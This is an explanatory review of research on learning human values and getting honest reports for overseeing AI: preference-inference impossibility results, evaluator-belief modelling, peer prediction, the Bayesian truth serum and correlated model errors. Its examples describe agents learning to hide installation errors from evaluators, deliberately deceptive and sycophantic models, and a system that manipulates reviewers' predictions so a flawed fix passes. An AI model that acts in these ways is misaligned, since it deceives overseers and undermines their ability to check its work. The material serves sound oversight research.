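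Scientists often choose between explanations that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this does not work here. Let $-p$ be the planner that does with any reward function what $p$ does with its negative. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

A person who pursues a goal fairly well therefore behaves exactly like someone who has the opposite goal and always acts against it. Describing the second person takes only two more minus signs, one to reverse the goal and one to reverse how the person pursues it. Some descriptions that fit the same behaviour are even simpler, such as one that gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does, so that the person never makes a mistake.

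Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any reasonable description of a person is much more complex than these, because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how serious they are. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full description would have to include the size of this effect and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

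This conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. The true description could be the simplest way to generate human behaviour, and then always choosing the simplest description would find it. Even so, it would be only very slightly simpler than its negative, and the difference could depend on the programming language used to measure simplicity.

A broader objection is that the same argument would rule out relying on simplicity in physics, yet physicists find simplicity useful even though anyone can add two cancelling minus signs to a theory. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, points out that when two physical theories make identical predictions, we can use either one. The choice does matter for values, because an AI system has to act on them, and one that adopted the opposite of people's goals would work against those people.

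Other researchers accept the result and look for assumptions that get around it. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves note that people often agree about who is being irrational. They conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which do not come from observation, and that developers will have to build some of these into AI systems.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) assumes that a person may have false beliefs or give too much weight to immediate rewards, and infers the person's beliefs, biases and preferences together. Even with these assumptions, a few actions are often consistent with several sets of preferences.

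An observer can sometimes learn more from a person with a known bias than from a perfectly rational one. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole regardless of which of two prizes is larger, so the observer learns nothing about the prizes. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger prize, but the observer can infer which prize is larger only by knowing that the person is an optimist.

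In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn biases from data. They describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who assumes people make only random errors cannot tell whether the student wanted to finish earlier or even later than they did.

Shah and colleagues tried to get around the impossibility result either by giving the algorithm some tasks in which it already knew the person's goal or by assuming that people are close to optimal. In simulations, learning a bias could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the gain was much smaller than the accuracy they lost by replacing exact planning calculations with a neural network.

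### Modelling what the evaluator believes

A developer who knows what evaluators think they saw has a better chance of separating their mistakes from their values. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, mention an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand. Some approved because they thought the hand was grasping a ball, when it was only in front of the ball. If the developer had known what they believed, their approval would have been good evidence that they wanted the hand to grasp the ball, and the developer could have rewarded real grasping.

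*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) gives an example simple enough to work through. An AI agent installs a driver for a graphics card and may then try to install CUDA, software that lets programs run calculations on the card. The evaluator sees only a log of messages, and the agent can use a command that hides errors. When the log mentions only the driver, the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped there and that it hid a failed CUDA installation.

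| After installing the driver | Log | Real value | Value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent installs CUDA | driver and CUDA | 11 | 11 |
| Agent stops | driver only | 1 | −2 |
| CUDA fails, visible error | driver and error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA fails, hidden error | driver only | −5 | −2 |

If CUDA installs successfully half the time, an attempt with visible errors is worth 3.5 on average and an attempt with hidden errors is worth 3. But the evaluator believes the attempt with hidden errors is worth 4.5, so training on this evaluator's feedback teaches the agent to hide errors.

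A more suspicious evaluator can cause a different problem. Suppose the evaluator is 90% sure that a log with only the driver hides a failure, and CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time. The agent should stop, which is worth 1, but to the evaluator stopping appears to be worth −4.4. Openly trying to install CUDA is worth −2.5, and the evaluator values it correctly. Training therefore teaches the agent to try the installation to avoid suspicion, even though stopping is better. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification.

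Now suppose the developer knows that the original evaluator considers the two explanations equally likely. The value of −2 for a log with only the driver then implies that

$$0.5\,v_{\text{stopped}} + 0.5\,v_{\text{hidden}} = -2$$

The real values, 1 for stopping and −5 for a hidden failure, satisfy this equation. But so do −5 for stopping and 1 for a hidden failure, which would make hiding errors better than stopping. More feedback on the same logs only gives the same equation again. If the evaluator sees everything that happened in one run where the agent stopped, and gives it a 1, the developer can calculate that a hidden failure is worth −5.

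Lang and colleagues tested four such cases with simulated evaluators. Ordinary training found the best behaviour in none of them, while training that took account of the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. It failed in the case in the table, where the values remained ambiguous. The values were also ambiguous in one of the three successful cases, and the researchers attributed that success to luck. They also proved that when no ambiguity remains, small errors in the developer's model of the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

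This approach requires a probability for every possible sequence of events, which is more than people can hold in their heads. Lang and Forré instead assume that people think in terms of features, such as whether a program is valid and whether it has a security vulnerability. Let $\lambda(\xi)$ list how strongly each feature is present in a behaviour $\xi$, and let $\epsilon(o)$ list how strongly the evaluator believes each is present after making observation $o$. If $R$ lists how much the evaluator likes each feature, then

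$$\text{feedback} = \langle \epsilon(o), R \rangle \qquad \text{real value} = \langle \lambda(\xi), R \rangle$$

where the angle brackets mean multiplying each strength by its weight and adding up the results. A developer who knows $\lambda$ and $\epsilon$ can use the feedback to work out $R$, and then calculate the real value of any behaviour.

Suppose an evaluator gives 4 points to a valid program that seems secure and −2 to a valid program with an obvious vulnerability. A vulnerability therefore lowers the rating by 6 points. If the program that seemed secure has a vulnerability that the evaluator missed, its real value is also −2. The evaluator's ratings show how much a vulnerability matters, but the developer can correct this rating only by learning about the vulnerability from another source.

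Ambiguity remains if some change $d$ in the weights would leave all the feedback the same but alter the value of a possible behaviour:

$$\langle \epsilon(o), d \rangle = 0 \text{ for every observation } o, \quad \text{but} \quad \langle \lambda(\xi), d \rangle \neq 0 \text{ for some behaviour } \xi$$

If the evaluator never notices a vulnerability in any program, for example, the weight on vulnerabilities could be −6 or +6. The developer can remove the ambiguity by ruling out such changes in advance or by showing the evaluator more varied examples. Evaluators need to recognise only some vulnerabilities.

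A developer is unlikely to know exactly which features an evaluator has in mind, so Lang and Forré introduce belief model covering. Model A covers model B if, for every set of weights B allows, A allows a set that produces the same feedback on every observation and the same value for every behaviour. A model that covers the evaluator's true belief model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true model. If it leaves none, it gives the right values, even if its features are quite different from the evaluator's.

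They suggest building such a model from the internal activity of a capable AI model, which would serve as the features. The developer would also need a version with the evaluator's blind spots, perhaps the same AI model instructed to think like a typical human evaluator, or a less capable copy from earlier in its training. The developer would fit the weights to human feedback using the version with blind spots, then apply them to the capable version.

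Lang and Forré call the proposal preliminary and report no experiments. They say it is unclear whether an AI model that imitates a person's answers also resembles that person in its internal activity. If the model detects vulnerabilities that the evaluators missed, the evaluators' high ratings will look like a liking for vulnerabilities. Checking the fit to the feedback would not reveal this error, for the reason Armstrong and Mindermann give.

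### What can supply the missing information

The developer needs evidence that depends on the program, not only on what the evaluators think of it, to tell a real flaw from a fringe belief. Sometimes the developer can get this evidence by waiting. If the program leaks passwords, somebody may eventually misuse them. But an outcome can arrive too late to be useful, and it shows only what followed the choice people made. For example, a patient who recovers after taking an AI system's advice might have recovered without it.

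Prediction markets, in which people trade contracts on future events, also depend on outcomes. Prelec and colleagues say their rule has the advantage of not needing outcomes, so it can handle questions such as what would have happened under a different public policy. The rule does answer these questions, but no outcome will show whether the surprising minority was right.

Expert checks are faster but expensive, so a developer might check only a sample. Suppose 500 programs produce the pattern of 70 approvals and an average prediction of 80%. Security experts examine 50 of them, chosen at random, and find that the dissenters were right on 40. The dissenters are then probably right on 80% of the rest, give or take 11 percentage points. Siding with them on the other 450 programs would lead to about 90 mistakes, and the developer would not know from the sample which programs were misjudged. The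 experts must also be able to see what the evaluators miss. Lang and colleagues similarly suggest combining a few expensive judgements from people who see everything with many cheap ones from people who see only part.

The developer can sometimes settle a single case with an experiment. If the dissenters supply an input and the program reveals a password, the flaw is real. A failed attempt is weaker evidence. Suppose a flaw and a fringe belief are equally likely at first, and people who have found a real flaw can demonstrate it 90% of the time. If the dissenters fail, the probability of a flaw falls from 50% to 9%.

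A formal proof can rule out a class of flaws for every possible input, and a computer can check each step without relying on anyone's opinion of the program. However, people still have to translate "never reveals a password" into mathematics, and they can all overlook the same gap. A program that satisfies their definition might still reveal a password through the time it takes to reply.

For values, the nearest equivalent to an expert check is a task in which the developer already knows what the person wants, as in the simulations by Shah and colleagues. The developer can learn the person's biases from that task and use them to infer what the person values in other tasks, but only if the person makes similar mistakes in both.

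On some questions, none of these remedies is available. Nobody can rerun history to see what a different policy would have done. If nearly everyone shares a moral blind spot, the experts probably share it too, and a proof would have to start from moral premises that people might wrongly accept or reject. How an AI system behaves in an unprecedented crisis may become clear only when the crisis comes, and a simulation is informative only if the system would behave the same way in reality. A developer who has to decide anyway can collect reports and state which assumptions lead to which answer, but has to choose between those assumptions using something other than the reports.

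## Language models as the respondents

A developer can also collect reports from AI models, which can answer thousands of questions cheaply. But the schemes described so far rely on assumptions about people, some of which don't hold for models.

A person who is offered a payment can think about how to earn it. A model in ordinary use gains nothing from a score, and it will learn to aim for a high one only if the developer trains it to, with a training reward in place of the payment. Models also share much of their training data, so their impressions are less likely to be independent than people's. A model's stated confidence may not express a stable belief, because the model produces the number in the same way as any other text. It might write 80% on one attempt and 60% on the next.

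### Scoring an answer by what it reveals about another

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts peer prediction to language models without asking any model to state its confidence. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. A separate predictor model estimates how likely one participant's answer is before and after reading another's. The paper calls this predictor the "expert", even though it may be weak. An answer earns a high score if reading it makes the other answers easier to predict.

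Let $A_s$ be the answer to be scored, $A_t$ another participant's answer, and $\Pr_j$ the probability given by predictor model $j$. The score is

$$S_s = \sum_t \sum_j \big[\log \Pr\nolimits_j(A_t \mid A_s) - \log \Pr\nolimits_j(A_t)\big]$$

Suppose the predictor model assigns a 20% probability to model B calling a program flawed, and raises this to 60% after reading model A's answer. If B does call it flawed, A's score is $\ln(0.6/0.2)$, or about 1.10. If A's answer had instead lowered the probability to 10%, A's score would have been about −0.69.

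Most answers in the experiments were 300 to 1,000 words long and included the participant's reasoning, so the predictor model had to assign a probability to a whole text. The researchers first showed it three other questions with both participants' answers, so it could learn how the two usually compare, but they never showed it the correct answers.

### Two guarantees of honesty

The first theorem assumes that all the models share a prior. If the participants' reward is this score, and the predictor models' reward is a logarithmic score for their own predictions, then honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher reward.

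In the earlier example, half of all programs are flawed and each impression is right 80% of the time. An honest participant expects the predictor model to raise the probability of the other participant's report from 50% to 68% if the two agree, and to lower it to 32% if they don't. The expected score is

$$0.68 \ln\frac{0.68}{0.5} + 0.32 \ln\frac{0.32}{0.5} \approx 0.07$$

A participant that reverses its answer has an expected score of −0.21. If all the participants always say "flawed", the predictor model can already predict their answers, so everyone scores zero. Agreeing regardless of the evidence therefore scores lower than honesty, unlike in the simplest peer-prediction scheme. If all the participants reverse their answers and the predictor model learns to predict this, they score as high as honest participants.

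Models trained on different data may not share a prior. The second theorem allows their priors to vary, but it requires limits on how much one answer can reveal about another ($I_0$) and on how far two models' probabilities for the same answer can differ ($L_0$). Honesty is then nearly an equilibrium, in that no one can gain more than $\epsilon$ by abandoning it, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the number of predictor models and the number of participants are both at least

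$$\frac{16B}{\epsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{B}{\epsilon}+\frac{K}{\delta}\right)$$

where $B$ is the sum of the two limits, $I_0 + L_0$, and $K$ is the number of possible answers. Suppose there are four possible answers, both limits equal 1, $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is 0.05. The theorem then asks for about 1,470 participants and as many predictor models. Even then, the permitted gain of 0.1 is larger than the honest participant's whole expected score of 0.07 in the example above. The scheme may work with far fewer models than the theorem requires, but only experiments can show that.

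### Repairing a deceptive model

In their main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then tried to restore that accuracy without using any correct answers.

The participants were four copies of the original Llama model, one of which had instructions to deceive. They answered questions from a set of 37,079 on 85 subjects, and a predictor model with 135 million parameters scored their answers. The researchers paired high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones and trained the damaged model on 120,000 such pairs to prefer the high-scoring answer. This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on ratings from a model judge with 7 billion parameters.

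Three of the four participants were honest copies of the same model, so the damaged model could recover by learning to answer as they did. The method had little effect on an ordinary Llama model. The experiment is good evidence that the score can identify a deceptive answer among mostly honest ones, but no evidence that it can correct mistakes the original model already made.

### Small predictors and large deceivers

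Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could separate honest answers from deceptive ones. They told some participants to give false but convincing answers, and compared peer prediction with model judges that rated each answer from 1 to 10. The judges did worse than chance against deceivers 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the size of the predictor model, and it tended to work better as the size gap widened.

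The researchers suggest that a strong predictor model can work out the answer alone, so reading an honest or deceptive answer has little effect on its score. A weak model has to rely on what it reads, so an honest answer helps it a lot and a deceptive one misleads it badly, which makes the difference in scores between the two larger.

The results do not vary regularly with the size of the predictor model. When the participants were two versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, one honest and one deceptive, a predictor model with 0.36 billion parameters gave the honest version the higher score on 79% of questions. A predictor with 3 billion parameters did so on only 44%, which is worse than chance, and one with 7 billion did so on 74%. A developer would have to test several predictors on questions with known answers, as the researchers recommend, and hope that the best one remains the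 best on harder questions.

One objection is that honest answers resemble one another, so the score may only measure how similar an answer is to those of an honest majority. The researchers found similar trends when they repeated the test with participants from three different model families, and with equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants. They also found similar trends with the reading model that Wen and colleagues had trained on human approval, which had not been told to deceive.

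The scores still depend on how many participants are deceivers. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter predictor model, a lone deceiver scored lower than the honest participants, but two or three deceivers scored higher. With a 0.36-billion-parameter predictor model, honest participants still outscored two deceivers, and the results against three were mixed.

These deceivers had the same instructions but did not coordinate. Models that agreed on a false story might be harder to detect, because each one's lie would help predict the others'. The theorems don't rule this out, since they show only that a participant cannot gain much by deceiving alone and, if priors are shared, that no other equilibrium gives a higher reward than honesty.

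### Deceit or shared error

A deceptive participant in these experiments could usually have given a better answer. The problem that matters most for using this method in oversight is when participants sincerely give the same wrong answer. Qiu and colleagues provide some evidence on this by comparing the answers' scores with their correctness. The table shows the correlations, which would be positive if correct answers tended to score higher.

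| Parameters of the predictor model or judge | Peer prediction | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

The participants were language models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters. With the largest predictor model, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. Qiu and colleagues note that the correlation between score and correctness is low even when the scoring is good, because an answer is either right or wrong, but this does not explain why some correlations are negative. When they averaged scores and accuracy by subject, the correlation was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

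The score can favour a shared mistake because it rewards an answer for helping to predict what another participant will say. In the earlier puzzle about the rolling circle, most people answer 3, but the right answer is 4. Suppose a predictor model gives a 60% chance that another participant will answer 3. It raises this to 90% after reading an answer of 3, and lowers it to 30% after reading an answer of 4. If the other participant does answer 3, the wrong answer scores 0.41 and the right one −0.69.

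The right answer can win only if reading it leads the predictor model to assign a probability above 90% to the other participant getting the puzzle wrong. This is possible. In slides for a talk on the method, Qiu and colleagues use the same puzzle to illustrate the idea that someone with more information can simulate someone with less. An answer that explains why people mistakenly say 3 might lead the predictor model to predict that others will say 3. But the participant has to include that explanation, and the predictor model has to take it into account.

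The slides also describe the problem that a participant has no reason to report something unconnected to what anyone else knows, because reporting it can't help to predict the others' answers. AISI's problem is similar, since the model knows more than anyone who judges it. Qiu and colleagues propose using a large and diverse group, perhaps including people, so that no model can be sure it is the only one that knows something. They add that this remedy and a similar one for collusion are "more like heuristics than robust solutions".

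### The truth serum as a reward against sycophancy

A sycophantic model often has the information to answer correctly but gives the answer its user prefers, so a scheme that rewards honesty should suit it. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) used the Bayesian truth serum as the training reward. For each true-or-false question, they presented a user's opinion and had one model write 64 responses. Each response contained an answer and an estimate of the percentage of people who would answer "true". The truth serum scored each response against all 64, including itself, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely.

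In a large group of ideal reasoners, following the user's opinion provably scores lower on average than answering honestly. Every reasoner sees the same opinion, so each should expect it to sway some of the others. Once they allow for this in their predictions, the user's answer is no longer surprisingly common.

The reward can encourage sycophancy while the model's predictions of how responses will split are inaccurate. Suppose the model would honestly answer "true" 70% of the time, but 20% of responses instead follow a user who says "false", so 44% of all responses are "false". If every response still predicts that 30% will be "false", then "false" earns $\ln(0.44/0.30)$, or about 0.38, and "true" earns about −0.22. The prediction score has to correct the predictions before the scheme can work. In four of the five versions of the truth serum tested, sycophancy rose for a while before it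 fell.

The trained model, SmolLM3-3B, answered 100 new questions, each with and without the user's opinion. The share of answers that changed fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%. Rewarding correct answers directly, which requires an answer key, had almost the same effect on sycophancy.

The result mostly did not hold for four other models tested on the same questions. Three showed no significant reduction. The fourth improved under one of two sets of instructions, but the researchers had used the correct answers to choose which version of it to test. They also trained each configuration only once.

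When SmolLM3-3B was trained without the prediction score, it gave the same answer to nearly every question under the training instructions, which also asked for a prediction. Its accuracy fell to about 50%, but its sycophancy score improved, because an answer that is always the same cannot change under pressure. Under instructions that asked only for an answer, the share of answers that changed rose by 24 percentage points. Training with only the prediction score reduced sycophancy almost as much as the full truth serum, which the theory cannot explain, because that score does not depend on whether the answer is honest. A simpler scheme that uses no predictions and rewards agreement more when the answer is rare also worked about as well. A version of the truth serum with stronger guarantees for small groups did not significantly reduce sycophancy.

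The truth serum therefore deserves less credit than the main result suggests, although the model did become more honest under pressure. Training on synthetic examples with known answers reduced the share of changed answers to 1%, and the truth serum used about 80 times as much computing. Mytsyk and colleagues recommend their method when computing is plentiful and correct answers are scarce. But in their theory, the reward draws out the model's own belief, so the method would not help if the model sincerely believed the wrong answer.

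### The surprisingly popular rule among models

In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Shuo Liu (2026) had four language models judge 871 code-review items, then used several versions of the truth serum, including the surprisingly popular rule, to choose between their answers. Every version was about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote, a statistically significant gap. A smaller test on 150 general questions showed the same pattern.

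The confidence attached to the answers was better calibrated, meaning it matched the share of right answers more closely. The average mismatch was 21 to 32% smaller than for the majority vote, depending on the version. Liu thinks both results occur because the truth serum makes the combined judgement less extreme, which loses some right answers but also reduces overconfidence.

Liu blames the loss of accuracy on the models' shared training data, their lack of strategic behavior, and stated confidences that do not form consistent beliefs. The small number of voters may also have contributed. With four models, one vote moves the actual share by 25 percentage points, but the rule's proof assumes a very large crowd.

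Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, offer a different explanation for the rule's weakness, arguing that the rule exploits a bias that is much less pronounced in capable models than in human crowds. They obtain the predictions by counting, across many questions, how often one model gives a certain answer when another gives a certain answer. If two models agree 80% of the time, for instance, one model's answer implies an 80% chance that the other gives the same answer.

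Suppose models A and B are always right, while C and D guess between two options. On one question, A and B choose the right option and C and D choose the wrong one. A and B always agree, so their agreement is no surprise. The right option gets two votes, fewer than the predicted total of 2.33, so the surprisingly popular rule selects the wrong option.

To avoid this, Ai and colleagues propose Inverse Surprising Popularity (ISP), a rule that replaces each prediction with the one that would have followed if the model had given a different answer. If B had chosen the other option, A would have been certain to choose it too. The predictions for the right option now add up to 1.67, which is less than its two votes, so the rule selects it. In effect, ISP gives extra weight to agreement between models that usually agree.

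This is sensible if the models agree because they are usually right, but not if they agree because they make the same mistakes. Ai and colleagues prove that ISP gives the right answer the largest lead on average, followed by a majority vote and then the surprisingly popular rule. Their main proof assumes that the models err independently once the right answer is fixed, though they extend it to a more general setting.

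Their second rule, Optimal Weight (OW), gives a model with accuracy $x$ on questions with $K$ options the weight

$$w = \ln\frac{(K-1)\,x}{1-x}$$

With two options, a model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one of the first kind can outvote five of the second. A developer without an answer key can estimate the accuracies from how often each pair of models agrees or by treating ISP's answers as correct. The results below are for four models, using either estimate for OW.

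| Questions | Majority vote | ISP | OW | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences between AI answers (UltraFeedback) | 72.2% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| Who will leave a maternal health programme (ARMMAN) | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

The gains are small but consistent. One version of OW beat the majority in 47 of 48 combinations of models and datasets. The researchers picked out 13,886 MMLU questions on which at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option. The majority was right on 17.2% of these, ISP on 18.7% and OW on 24.8%. OW did considerably better than the majority, but random guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time.

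The surprisingly popular rule may still work among models. In the human experiments, people who knew that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania also knew that others would say Philadelphia. Ai and colleagues calculate their predictions only from which models gave which answers, not from what the question was, so the predictions cannot include that kind of knowledge. A fairer test would use a model that recognised a common misconception and predicted its popularity.

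### How alike models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. If both picked a wrong option at random on a four-option question, they would agree a third of the time. The models' errors were substantially correlated, and more so when the models shared a developer or underlying architecture. More accurate models also had more similar errors. Replacing weak models with strong ones may therefore reduce the number of mistakes but make the remaining ones more likely to be shared.

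*Consensus is Not Verification* (2026) attributes such agreement to shared priors rather than shared knowledge. It points out that the well-known gains from asking a model many times depend on an automatic way to check the answers, such as running code.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions about Colombian law. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

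Problems with the questions caused some of these shared errors. Of the ten hardest questions, two referred to a document the models had not been given, one was about a ruling issued after their training, and one had a mistake in its answer options. But these are too few to explain the overall pattern.

Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and conclude that the group "knows" the answer even though no rule can recover it without an answer key. The figure does not support this, because if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on $1 - 0.75^{15}$, or 98.7%, of the questions. The researchers tested only a majority vote, so the experiment does not show that every other rule would fail.

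### When a panel of models helps

Ning Liu's *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reached a much more favourable conclusion about agreement between models. Liu compared methods of choosing among 12 answers that one model, Qwen3-235B, wrote to each question. The first method took the most common of the 12. In the second, four models from different developers, including Qwen, each solved the question once, and the answer that most of them gave was chosen.

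| Questions | One model's most common answer | Panel's choice | Best possible choice | All four models agree on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 36.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% | 0% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 65.4% | 72.6% | 79.1% | 4.0% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 95.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% | 0.4% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 33.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 43.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% | 14.3% |

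The panel did better on all five, although the gain on GPQA could be due to chance and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. It also matched or beat four models trained specifically to judge answers.

Liu's findings differ from the Colombian study's partly because Liu compared the vote with repeated answers from one model, while Manrique and colleagues compared it with the best of 15 models. The 15 models averaged 74.6% on the Colombian questions, so their vote was almost ten points better than the average member. Liu acknowledges that a vote does not beat the strongest member when the members are very unequal. In the Colombian study, the models' scores ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%, and every model had an equal vote.

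Different models also make less similar errors than one model answering repeatedly. Liu found an average correlation of 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models from one family and 0.47 between models from different families. By the earlier formula, four answers from one model count as 1.3 independent votes, and one answer from each of four models from different families counts as only 1.7.

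The kind of question matters too. A vote can succeed even when most models are wrong, as long as they give different wrong answers. In mathematics, a wrong calculation can end in almost any number, but on a multiple-choice question there are only a few wrong options. Liu's formula for the chance that all $M$ models agree on a wrong answer is

$$s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1} \frac{(1-a)k + j}{k+j}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

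where $a$ is the models' average accuracy, $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, and $s$ is the chance that a model that errs gives the most tempting wrong answer. Suppose four models are each right 60% of the time, with a correlation of 0.5. All four are then wrong on 19% of questions, compared with 2.6% if they erred independently. If $s$ is 0.3, they agree on a wrong answer only 0.2% of the time. If $s$ is 0.9, they do so 12.5% of the time.

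Liu concludes that models share few mistakes in mathematics and more in science. The results for AIME and GPQA fit this pattern, but OlympiadBench does not, since its rate of unanimous mistakes was higher than GPQA's. The subject may matter less than how tempting a particular wrong answer is.

A developer who has some known answers can use them to give more accurate models more weight. *Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) studied seven models whose errors had an average correlation of 0.285, making them equivalent to 2.58 independent models. The group's most common answer was right on 88.6% of 555 questions, while the best model was right on 95.3%. Weighting each model by its record on other questions raised the group's accuracy to 96.2%, about five more right answers than the best model alone.

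*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) found a similar benefit in forecasting. Fifteen models estimated probabilities for questions from a prediction market. Douven used 160 older questions to learn how to combine the estimates, then tested the result on 94 questions settled after all the models' training ended. The learned combinations were more accurate than any single model and than simple averages. The newer questions mattered because some models could have seen the outcomes of the older ones in training. When Douven used only the newer questions, the apparent advantage of the leading models over smaller ones fell from 35.8% to 8.9%.

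Weighting the models' votes can correct for differences in their reliability, but it makes no difference when they all agree. Liu suggests accepting only unanimous answers and examining the rest more closely. On MATH-500, the four models were unanimous on 85% of the problems and right on 99.5% of those. On MMLU-Pro, their unanimous answers were right only 70.2% of the time, and unanimity is already the strictest standard of agreement.

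## Using error-prone human judgement to oversee AI answers

When AI models share a mistake, comparing their answers won't reveal it, so a developer may ask people for an independent check. But people share mistakes too. One way to allow for this is to combine their judgements using a rule that can overturn a majority. Another is to ask people much narrower questions and accept only conclusions that would still hold if some of their answers were wrong.

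### A training label from votes and predictions

Suppose an AI system writes a fix for a bug. Twenty evaluators each approve or reject it, and each predicts what share of the group will approve. Fourteen approve it and predict 90% approval. Six reject it and predict 75%. The mean prediction is

$$\frac{14 \times 90\% + 6 \times 75\%}{20} = 85.5\%$$

Only 70% actually approve, so the surprisingly popular rule labels the fix "reject", and the reward model learns to give similar fixes a low score. Under a majority vote, the label would have been "approve", and the model would have learned to give them a high score.

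With these predictions, a fix needs 18 approvals out of 20 to pass. That standard is sensible if evaluators approve most fixes whether or not they work. The predictions fit an ideal case in which 68% of fixes are sound, 97% of evaluators approve a sound fix and 70% approve a flawed one. If the evaluators err independently, the rule passes about 4% of flawed fixes and rejects about 3% of sound ones, while a majority vote passes 95% of flawed fixes.

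The rule works less well with small groups. When three people judge each fix, a single rejection fails it. The rule then passes 34% of flawed fixes and rejects 9% of sound ones, while a majority vote of three passes 78% of flawed fixes.

Developers usually combine judgements in ways that favour the majority. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) describes majority voting and rank aggregation as the standard methods for preference data. For its public dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) keeps the three most similar judgements of each pair of answers and averages them, so that outliers do not distort the result. If two out of five evaluators have noticed a flaw, this procedure is likely to discard at least one of their judgements. Developers also face the choice of whether to remove evaluators who give too many unexpected responses, as *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes.

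In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that removing highly inconsistent evaluators from preference data flipped the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

No published study appears to have used meta-predictions to label human preference data for training an AI system, so the example of the 20 evaluators is only an illustration. *SP-Rank* suggests the idea but does not test it on AI answers. The most similar method is *VPO* (2024), which uses the number of votes for each answer to set how strongly a model is trained to prefer one answer over another. It would treat 14 votes to 6 as weaker support than 20 to 0, but it would still favour approval.

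### Unfamiliar tasks and extra work

The proposal depends on evaluators' predictions, and people reading unfamiliar code may have little idea what others will think of it. If all 20 evaluators had predicted 60% approval, the flawed fix would have passed, because actual approval was higher, at 70%.

However, the developer can check predictions against the actual votes without knowing whether the fix works. Evaluators can therefore practise with feedback, and the developer can return to a majority vote on types of task where predictions remain poor. Even people who know only the usual approval rate for such fixes, about 88% in the ideal case, would produce the right label, but the developer could calculate that rate from past votes without asking anyone. Predictions are worth collecting when evaluators can tell that a fix is unusual, for instance because its flaw is easy to overlook. Even accurate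 predictions do not rule out a fringe belief.

The extra question also takes time. If it adds a quarter to the work on each fix, the developer could have hired 25 people to vote instead of 20 to vote and predict. In the ideal case, though, the five additional votes would raise the chance that a majority passes a flawed fix from 95% to 98%. The developer can also save time by asking only five randomly chosen evaluators for predictions, since their average would typically be within about three points of the full group's.

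A developer with access to experts would do better to use the rule to decide which fixes the experts should read. In the ideal case, the rule would flag about 325 of 1,000 fixes, including about 308 of the 319 flawed ones. An expert who reads the flagged fixes can correct the 17 false alarms, so the developer does not have to trust every surprising minority.

### Training against the rule

A more serious problem arises once an AI system trains on the labels. Suppose that 70 of every 100 fixes are sound, 25 have a flaw that 30% of evaluators notice, and 5 have a flaw that nobody notices. A majority vote passes almost all the fixes, so about 30% of the approved fixes are flawed. If the rule catches every flaw that some evaluators notice, only 7% of the approved fixes are flawed. But no evaluator can see the remaining flaws, and further training can make them more common, as it can with other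 errors that survive review.

The rule still has an advantage over a majority vote, which rewards the same invisible flaws and many visible ones too. But that advantage may not hold if the system learns to influence evaluators' predictions as well as hide its flaws. For example, it might describe its fix as a controversial approach that many reviewers dislike. If approvers then predict 70% approval and the others predict 50%, the mean prediction falls to 64%, and the same flawed fix passes because its actual approval, 70%, is higher. Paying evaluators for accurate predictions would give them a reason to ignore such remarks.

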